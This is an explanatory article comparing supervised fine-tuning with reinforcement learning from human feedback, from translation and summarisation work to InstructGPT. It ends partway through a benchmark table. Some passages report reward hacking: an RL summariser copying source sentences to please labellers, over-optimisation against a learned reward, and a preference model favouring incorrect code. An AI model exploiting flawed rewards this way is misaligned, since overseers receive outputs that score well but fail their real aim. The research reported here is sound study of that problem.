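# Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning for instruction following: the early debate and why reinforcement learning became effective at scale

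## How demonstrations and rewards train a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways to turn a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions. In SFT, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to reproduce those answers. In RL, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used both to train InstructGPT, the instruction-following model it announced in January 2022, and researchers have since disputed how much the RL stage adds.

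Supervised fine-tuning is simple because it needs only one model and the same loss function as pretraining. RL from human feedback is more complicated. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it involves training several language models and sampling from one of them throughout training. They also give the usual reason for accepting this complexity, which is that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. Whether that reason is good enough depends partly on how each kind of training changes a model.

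### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text, so it treats an instruction as more text to continue. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as though the prompt came from a random web page, where such a sentence could easily belong to a list.

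Newer and larger base models behave similarly. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, prompts Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but it has not been trained to stop after answering, so it goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

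Copying demonstrations looked promising because a pretrained model can have abilities that its answers don't show. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the company's fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If fine-tuning mostly selects one of many ways of responding that the model can already produce, a modest number of demonstrations might be enough.

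### Training on demonstrations

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. For a demonstration with prompt $x$ and answer $y^*$, SFT adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 costs nothing, one at probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. The sum runs over the tokens of the answer and leaves out those of the prompt. Each token counts according to its improbability under the model, whether it is a comma or the digit on which the whole answer depends.

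Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, averages this loss over everything the writers of the demonstrations might produce and splits the result into two parts. The first is the variability of the writers' own answers, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the writers' distribution of answers to the model's. This is the average, over the writers' answers, of the log ratio of the writers' probability to the model's, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. A model trained perfectly with SFT would therefore answer the way its demonstrators do, including when they answer badly. The loss has no term for quality, so quality affects training only through the choice of who writes the demonstrations and which answers the developers keep.

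### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a measure of answer quality part of the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which was used for InstructGPT. It still begins with SFT. The developers then sample several answers to the same prompt and ask people to rank them. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

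The comparisons train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, in place of a next token. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

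An answer with reward 1 should therefore beat one with reward 0 about 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative log of this probability for the choices people really made,

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

with $y_w$ now the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Only differences between scores matter here. Add 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt and the loss stays the same, so the zero point is arbitrary.

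Next comes the RL stage. The model in training, which the RL literature calls the policy, generates answers to a supply of prompts, and training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that, without the penalty, variety would be lost even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, because the best possible policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring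 answer.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can pay, which means that $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ must come to the same number for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words: take the starting probabilities, multiply each by an exponential of its reward, and normalise. An answer that starts out ten times less likely than another needs a reward $2.3\beta$ higher to draw level, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

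Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible text. Training has to approach the optimum by sampling, and the tool for this is the policy gradient. Text comes in discrete tokens, so one cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the parameters, but one can differentiate the probability of having produced the text. Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the gradient of the expected reward is

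$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In practice, the training algorithm samples an answer, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. To include the penalty, it subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward. Gradient estimates from a handful of samples are noisy. The standard remedy, explained in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to subtract a baseline such as the average reward. This reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, and it pushes down the probability of worse-than-average answers. Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that takes several steps on each batch of samples and limits how much the policy can gain by moving far from the version that generated the samples.

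The SFT update follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. The reinforcement learning update uses a gradient of the same form, but differs in where the answer comes from and in the number that multiplies the gradient.

### Three answers, worked through

Take the moon-landing prompt and suppose that only three answers exist. A is an explanation that a child could follow. B is correct but pitched at adults. C is a list of further requests, the base model's habit. Suppose also that the only parameters are three logits, the raw scores that a model exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities. (A real model has logits for tokens, not for whole answers.)

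| | A: simple explanation | B: correct, too hard | C: more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SFT update to the logits, with A as the demonstration | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Expected policy-gradient update to the logits | +0.13 | +0.045 | −0.175 |
| Optimum of the penalised objective, β = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Answer returned by best-of-4 sampling | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

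The SFT update is one minus the starting probability for A, and the negative of the starting probability for B and C. It lowers both B and C because neither is the demonstrated answer. The size of each decrease depends on how likely the answer was, not on how good it was. Repeating the step with the same demonstration moves A's probability toward 1.

The policy gradient multiplies each answer's probability by the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. B's reward is above that average, so B rises. The steps are smaller than in SFT, mainly because only one sample in five is A. They are also averages over the possible samples, and the update from a single sample can be quite different. With 0.35 as the baseline, drawing A gives updates of +0.52, −0.195 and −0.325 for A, B and C. Drawing C gives +0.07, +0.105 and −0.175, which improves the model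 even though C earned no reward.

The optimal probabilities are the weights 0.2e², 0.3e and 0.5, or 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, each divided by their sum. The average reward is then about 0.675, and the objective, after subtracting the penalty for drift, is 0.51. Putting all the probability on A would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for an objective of 0.20, which is less than the 0.35 the model had before training. B ends slightly below where it started because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds the value of the objective at the optimum, and 0.5 is slightly less than 0.51. The result is sensitive to β, with A getting 99% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 23% at β = 5.

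The two updates also need different inputs. SFT needs one good answer to the prompt, written by a person or, in distillation, by another model. It doesn't need ratings of the model's own answers. The policy gradient doesn't need a good answer to be supplied, but it needs a scorer that can rate whatever the model writes, and it trains on the model's own text (on-policy data), sampled afresh as the model changes. Lambert counts four networks in PPO: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates how well a partial answer is going. If A's starting probability were one in a million, a demonstration would still raise it at full strength, but sampling would rarely produce A.

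*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly how the two are related. If the model receives a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word and 0 for anything else, the expected policy gradient in the example is +0.16, −0.06 and −0.10. Dividing these values by A's probability of 0.2 gives the SFT update. Wu and colleagues think this division is a flaw, because it gives the least likely demonstrations the largest weights and training overfits to them. Their variant of SFT cancels the effect by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability. It raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math across five mathematics benchmarks by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT, though this model is specialised in mathematics. The division also lets SFT teach a model something it would almost never have written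 by itself, so removing it will probably make behaviour that is new to the model harder to learn from demonstrations.

The toy example leaves out the major effect of sharing parameters across prompts. In a neural network, an update for one prompt changes the answers to thousands of others because they all use the same parameters. We cannot tell from these formulas which method spreads good behaviour better to new prompts, so that has to be tested experimentally.

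### Between copying and reinforcement

A developer can also train a model to copy its own text, or use policy gradients on text written by other people. Several popular methods mix text sources and training methods in this way.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers, scores them and returns the best, without training the policy. With four draws in the example, it returns A if A appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. Every user request then requires generating and scoring four answers. Rejection sampling does this extra work only during training. As Lambert describes it, developers generate several answers per prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the starting model on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss. Expert iteration repeats such a cycle. A search procedure finds better answers than the model's first attempts, supervised learning moves the model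 towards them, and the improved model starts the next round. One example is STaR, which discards the model's wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024).

All of these training methods use the SFT loss, but they are close to RL. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that SFT on only the valid answers among a model's own samples moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the others. If A and B are both valid, the policy gradient is +0.10, +0.15 and −0.25. The valid samples are two-fifths A and three-fifths B, and fine-tuning on them gives +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5, which is the same direction at twice the length.

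SFT can also use graded rewards. Fan shows that if one samples answers from the starting model and weights each answer's SFT loss by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the training target is the same $\pi^*$ that solves the penalised RL problem. In the example, the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and a perfect fit gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. Fan cautions that only the targets are equivalent, and practical algorithms may not reach them. When a model cannot match $\pi^*$ exactly, the two methods also lead to different errors, because the weighted SFT loss penalises the model for missing answers that $\pi^*$ favours, while the RL objective penalises it for producing answers that $\pi^*$ disfavours.

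*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the special case where every example has a reward of +1 and the data do not depend on the model. It notes that an objective without negative examples has an upper bound, so training stays stable. An objective that also lowers the probability of bad answers has no such bound and can wreck the model. But if the bad answers are dropped, the model can't learn from them, as with the sample of C above.

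Two methods that push a model in the same direction for one step can still produce different results over a whole training run. *Echo Chamber* (2025) compared expert iteration with PPO on language models of 150 million parameters whose pretraining data included mathematics problems. Expert iteration consistently did worse, even with a comparable number of training samples. Each round used the latest model to generate new correct answers but then went back to fine-tuning the original base model, and the paper suggests that this restart may have slowed the change. The result is evidence against only one version of expert iteration, on very small models, but it shows that the algebra above does not predict which method will perform better.

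Whether rejection sampling counts as SFT or RL depends on how "RL" is defined. In the narrow sense, it means policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and in the broad sense, any learning from scores on the model's own answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) uses the broad sense, since all of its "RL" experiments are expert iteration with a supervised loss. Rafailov and colleagues lean towards the narrow sense. They call their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), "RL-free", although it optimises the same penalised objective as RLHF. DPO rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the extra term and leaves a classification loss on pairs of answers, which needs no separate reward model and no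 sampling during training. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that even standard RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, so calling it RL merely redescribes it.

Part of the dispute over SFT depends on which of these definitions is used. If a model fine-tuned on its own best answers performs as well as one trained with PPO, then SFT is sufficient in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense RL has worked and only PPO was unnecessary. A model that learns only from human-written answers, with no scores on its own text, is much more direct evidence about whether copying is enough. Distillation complicates even that case, because a student model can copy answers from a teacher trained with RLHF. The student's training is then pure SFT, but the quality of the answers it copies comes partly from the teacher's RL.

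## First comparisons on summaries and benchmark tasks, 2019 to 2021

Researchers spent several years applying RL to translation and summarisation before OpenAI used it to make a model follow instructions, and the results gave them good reasons to doubt the method. Neither task had a reliable automatic score. Developers rewarded models for overlap with a human-written text, measured by BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarisation, but a model can increase this overlap without writing better.

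*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system trained first on human translations and then with RL, using BLEU as the reward. For English to French, RL raised the BLEU score of eight combined models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters compared 500 translations and gave the system 4.46 before RL, 4.44 after RL, and human translations 4.82. Google left RL out of its experiments on production data.

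In summarisation, RL could raise automatic scores while making the text harder to read. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that RL on ROUGE raised one ROUGE score on news articles from 38.30 to 41.16, while human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of ten. One summary of a Formula 1 story included the text "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." Training on the supervised and RL losses together produced the most readable summaries, rated 7.04.

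RL was also hard to run. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) attributed the difficulty to RL's instability, especially with deep models and large datasets, although they did use it to build a state-of-the-art Chinese-English system. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that RL had produced some gains in isolated experiments but had difficulty improving on stronger baselines.

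### A reward that rewards everything

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a German-English system with a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, and the expected policy gradient under it is zero. But training updates use individual samples, and without a baseline they make every sampled word more likely. The model mostly samples words that are already probable, so those words tend to become more probable. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it accounts for much of RL's apparent improvement in translation.

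They also simulated how far RL can raise the right word's rank in a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Even with a noise-free reward and a high learning rate, the right word reached first place within 100,000 steps only if it started second. In their real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. This is the same sampling problem as in the moon-landing example.

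Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that the reward does matter when the model has something left to learn. On the kind of text it had already trained on, RL added about half a BLEU point at most, so a real reward had little room to beat a constant one. They then moved a model to a new domain, where it started at 20.35:

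| Training on the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| RL, constant reward | 20.35 |
| RL, BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| RL, BLEU reward, with baseline and tuned sampling | 24.86 |
| RL variant with five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| SFT on the reference translations | 29.38 |

This answers the strong version of the criticism, but the last row shows that SFT beat every RL variant, even though the RL models trained on the metric used in the test. The comparison is not quite fair, because the RL models saw only scores, not the reference translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer see RL as useful when scores are available but references aren't. They also note that all of these RL methods would fail if they started from a random model, because it would never write a translation that earns any reward. At this point, anyone with plenty of good demonstrations had little reason to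 prefer RL.

### Summaries scored by people

Because there was no good score to use, OpenAI learned one from human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 using a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. This worked with very little data for simple matters of style. Labellers preferred book excerpt continuations from a model trained with 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was happy text and 86% when it was vivid description.

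The summarisation experiments used 60,000 labels and gave strange results. The main RL model started from GPT-2, with no SFT on summaries, and labellers compared its summaries with those from several alternatives.

| Share of cases in which labellers preferred the RL model to | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| the human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
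| the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The RL model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying did make the summaries more truthful. Of 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the RL model contained only claims that the post supported, against 8 from the SFT model, which paraphrased badly and often swapped names. But the same labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, which is hard to accept as a judgement of quality. The SFT model scored higher on ROUGE than the pure RL model, and a combination of SFT and RL scored higher than both.

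The optimisation worked here, but the labels were the problem. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with the labellers 46% of the time. The researchers admit they failed to catch the copying, partly because labels arrived continuously during training and were hard to check.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much of their effort into the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team used SFT to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts.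 They then trained the models with RL against a reward model. They released about 65,000 of the comparisons.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter RL model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the SFT model's, which explains about a third of the gap between the two, but with length controlled, people still preferred them to the human summaries about 65% of the time. The RL model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for that purpose, despite having no training on news summaries.

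This was the first strong result for RL over SFT on a language task. The SFT model was trained to copy Reddit users, and a perfect imitator would win about half of its comparisons with them, so 43% was already fairly near the level that the demonstrations allowed. The experiment shows that RL beats copying ordinary summaries, but not how it compares with copying excellent ones. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that the comparisons had taken thousands of hours of labelling and that cost kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the baseline. The RL run for the larger model took another 320 GPU-days.

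They also measured what happens when the KL penalty is too weak. Although a learned reward is a better target than ROUGE, a model can still optimize it too far. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The two OpenAI experiments don't support the idea that RL needs a very large model. A 774-million-parameter model learned to do what its labellers rewarded, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better than the demonstrations it was trained on. Using a larger policy or reward model did help, and the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.8% with each doubling of its size. However, summarising Reddit posts is a much narrower task than following arbitrary instructions.

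### Many tasks phrased as instructions

Google researchers tried to reach that breadth with SFT alone. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a pretrained 137-billion-parameter model and 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation, question answering and sentiment classification. They wrote ten templates for each dataset that turned its examples into instructions ("Please translate this sentence to French"), then fine-tuned the model on the mixture to produce FLAN. To test whether it could handle new instructions, they sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and, for each group, tested a version of the model fine-tuned without it.

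FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in the prompt. When the team fine-tuned on inputs and outputs without instructions, performance on unseen tasks was substantially worse, so the wording of the instructions accounted for some of the improvement. Fine-tuning helped less on tasks that already involved continuing text. On seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of them built around unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

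The team then repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Fine-tuning improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

SFT therefore also had a size threshold, at least in this experiment. If SFT also makes small models worse, any claim that RL helps only large models may reflect a problem with small models rather than with RL.

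*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), published a month later, cast doubt on this threshold. It used nearly the same method to train T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Fine-tuning also improved a 3-billion-parameter version, which is well below the size at which FLAN's method did harm. The paper offers two possible reasons. T0 started from T5, which Google had pretrained mainly to fill in missing words, and its prompts, written by 36 contributors, were more varied. No experiment separated their effects.

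Later work suggests that the limit for T5 is far below 8 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports fine-tuning T5 models of five sizes on up to about 1,800 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks kept rising with the number of tasks for every size except the smallest, which peaked early. This pattern fits the capacity explanation, but it makes more sense to treat FLAN's threshold as a finding about one family of models and one set of prompts than as a general rule about SFT.

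A prompt alone, without further training, can make small models perform worse. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic's models on writing Python functions, with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. The smaller models wrote worse code with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

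The FLAN and T0 evaluations also covered only part of what people want from an assistant, since most of the tests have short answers that are right or wrong. OpenAI's labellers later preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN or T0 data.

### Judging answers and writing them

Askell and colleagues also made the widest comparison by model size in this period, using seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their data consisted of pairs of answers, one better than the other. They trained one set of models to imitate the better answer, which is SFT, and another set as preference models, also called reward models.

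The researchers then tested how well both kinds of model could tell good answers from bad ones. A preference model gives each answer a score, and the higher score counted as its choice. An imitation model doesn't produce scores, so the researchers used the answer with the higher average log-probability per token under that model.

On ranked tasks, where quality comes in degrees, preference models did much better than imitation, and their lead often grew with model size. These tasks included Stiennon's summary comparisons and a test of which of two scenarios is more pleasant. On binary tasks, such as telling code that passes its tests from code that fails, the two methods performed about equally. Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive, because imitation on ranked data must either use only the very best answers, which leaves few examples, or copy many mediocre ones. They also warn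 that imitation had an unusually strong start on code, because the base models had already been trained on a lot of Python.

None of these models went through RL. The experiment measured how well models judge answers, though people have often taken it as evidence about how well RL trains them, a reading that calls for caution. Askell and colleagues expected RL to improve roughly in proportion to the quality of the preference model, but they did not test this.

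First, a model can write well but rank answers poorly. Stiennon and colleagues found that when both summaries came from RL models, the log-probabilities of their SFT models matched human preferences no better than chance, whereas their reward models matched them 62% of the time. The same SFT models wrote usable summaries, but they had been trained only to imitate answers, not to rank them.

Second, a preference model that ranks a fixed set of answers well can fail once training starts finding answers that the model overrates. The coding experiment showed a mild form of this, even though picking the best of a set of samples is a much weaker search than RL. In some cases, as the set grew, the program that the preference model ranked highest became less likely to be correct.

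The tie on binary tasks is equally weak evidence about RL with pass/fail rewards, which later proved very successful. A program can score code directly by running tests, so this training needs no preference model.

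## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant: the effect of model size, 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested RL on general instruction following, with models of several sizes. People preferred the answers of the RL-trained models at small sizes as well as large ones. Anthropic also found that RLHF made its small models less accurate on standard benchmarks and its large models more accurate. This gives limited support to the claim that RL helps only above a certain size, because Anthropic compared its RLHF models with base models, which doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

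### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The contractors also had to write the first prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely wrote instructions. Later prompts came from customers who had tried an early InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, in OpenAI's web interface. The mix of contractor and customer prompts differed greatly between the three stages of training.

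| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11% | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 100% | nothing |

The test prompts also came from customers, but not from any whose prompts were in the training data. So the SFT model learned mostly from invented prompts, while the reward model and the RL stage used mostly customer prompts like those in the test.

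The demonstrations were also less varied than their number suggests, because OpenAI built several of them from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples. Answers to the labellers' own prompts were short, averaging 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, whereas 46% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing such as stories and emails. Training on 13,000 full-length answers to real customer prompts would probably have produced a stronger SFT model, so some of RL's advantage over SFT in this experiment may come from weaknesses in the SFT data.

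The InstructGPT team trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable to train and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter version produced equally good policies. Using the same reward model throughout makes the policy sizes easier to compare, but it also means that the smallest policy was trained with a reward model more than four times its size.

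The RL objective had one new term. To the reward and the KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues added the ordinary pretraining objective:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

OpenAI set $\gamma = 27.8$ and used eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in RL, so the model kept training on next-token prediction on general text while it learned from rewards. OpenAI calls this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. The version with $\gamma = 0$ is plain PPO.

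The SFT model that labellers judged was not the one the RL policies started from, which complicates every comparison between the SFT and RL models. The team trained the judged model on the demonstrations 16 times over and picked it for its high reward-model score. The RL policies started from a model trained on the demonstrations only twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The choice of starting model did not seem to affect performance after PPO much, so the difference probably matters little for the preference results, but it could matter for the benchmarks.

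### What RL added to people's preferences

Labellers liked GPT-3's answers least. They liked its answers more when the prompt contained worked examples, SFT's answers more than those, and PPO's most. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the winning one was used. Labellers preferred InstructGPT at all three model sizes, and adding the pretraining term made little difference to this preference.

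In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the small model had gone through both SFT and RL, and GPT-3 had gone through neither. The large InstructGPT, which labellers preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time, had also gone through both. The comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model comes closest to isolating the effect of RL.

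| 175B InstructGPT compared with | Share of cases in which labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on OpenAI's demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the T0 data | 79% |

The 73% figure should be treated with some caution. It appears in the preprint's introduction without a model size, although the models listed beside it all have 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues left it out of the introduction to the version published at the NeurIPS conference. It also fits poorly with the other results. If SFT is better than prompting, InstructGPT should beat the SFT model less often than it beats prompted GPT-3, but it beat the SFT model 73% of the time and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The margins of error, 2 and 4 points respectively, are wide enough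 that the true order could be the reverse.

Comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models provide another check on InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model. The FLAN model won 30% of its comparisons with SFT, and the T0 model won 27%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these three win rates imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won only 78% and 79%, which would imply a win rate over SFT of 58% to 60%. Human preferences don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the true gap between InstructGPT and SFT could be a good deal smaller than 73% implies.

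The difference changes RL's estimated share of the total improvement over GPT-3. Measured in log-odds, that share would be nearly three-fifths with a 73% win rate. At 58% to 60%, it was about a fifth, and SFT accounted for most of the improvement. Either way, the largest model was better after RL than after SFT alone. For the smaller models, the paper plots win rates against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model without stating the numbers, so its text supports the ranking at those sizes but no precise estimate of the gap.

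FLAN and T0 were each trained on roughly a million examples, yet each lost more than two-thirds of its comparisons with a model fine-tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attributed InstructGPT's lead over them partly to the type of task. Classification and question answering, which dominate public datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up 57%. Choosing demonstrations that resembled real requests therefore improved the model roughly as much as RL did afterwards, or considerably more if the lower estimate of RL's effect is right.

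The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 depended little on the choice of judges or prompts. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the models had not simply learned the personal tastes of the labellers who trained them. The results also barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. The team tried these prompts because the original ones, written for instruction-following models, might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

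Labellers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. It still did poorly when an instruction contained several constraints, for example a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These comparisons again measure the combined effect of SFT and RL.

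### What RL cost on benchmarks

An alignment tax is the loss in other abilities that comes from training a model to be helpful or harmless. OpenAI worried about it for a practical reason. As OpenAI explained in its announcement, developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes their models worse at tasks people care about. (The models it deployed used a slightly different training method from those in the paper.)

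Ouyang and colleagues give benchmark scores for GPT-3, SFT and PPO at each size, which show how much of the alignment tax came from each stage. The table shows the change in score at each stage when the prompt contained worked examples. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The PPO models in the table were trained without mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage.

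| | SFT minus GPT-3: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | PPO minus SFT: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
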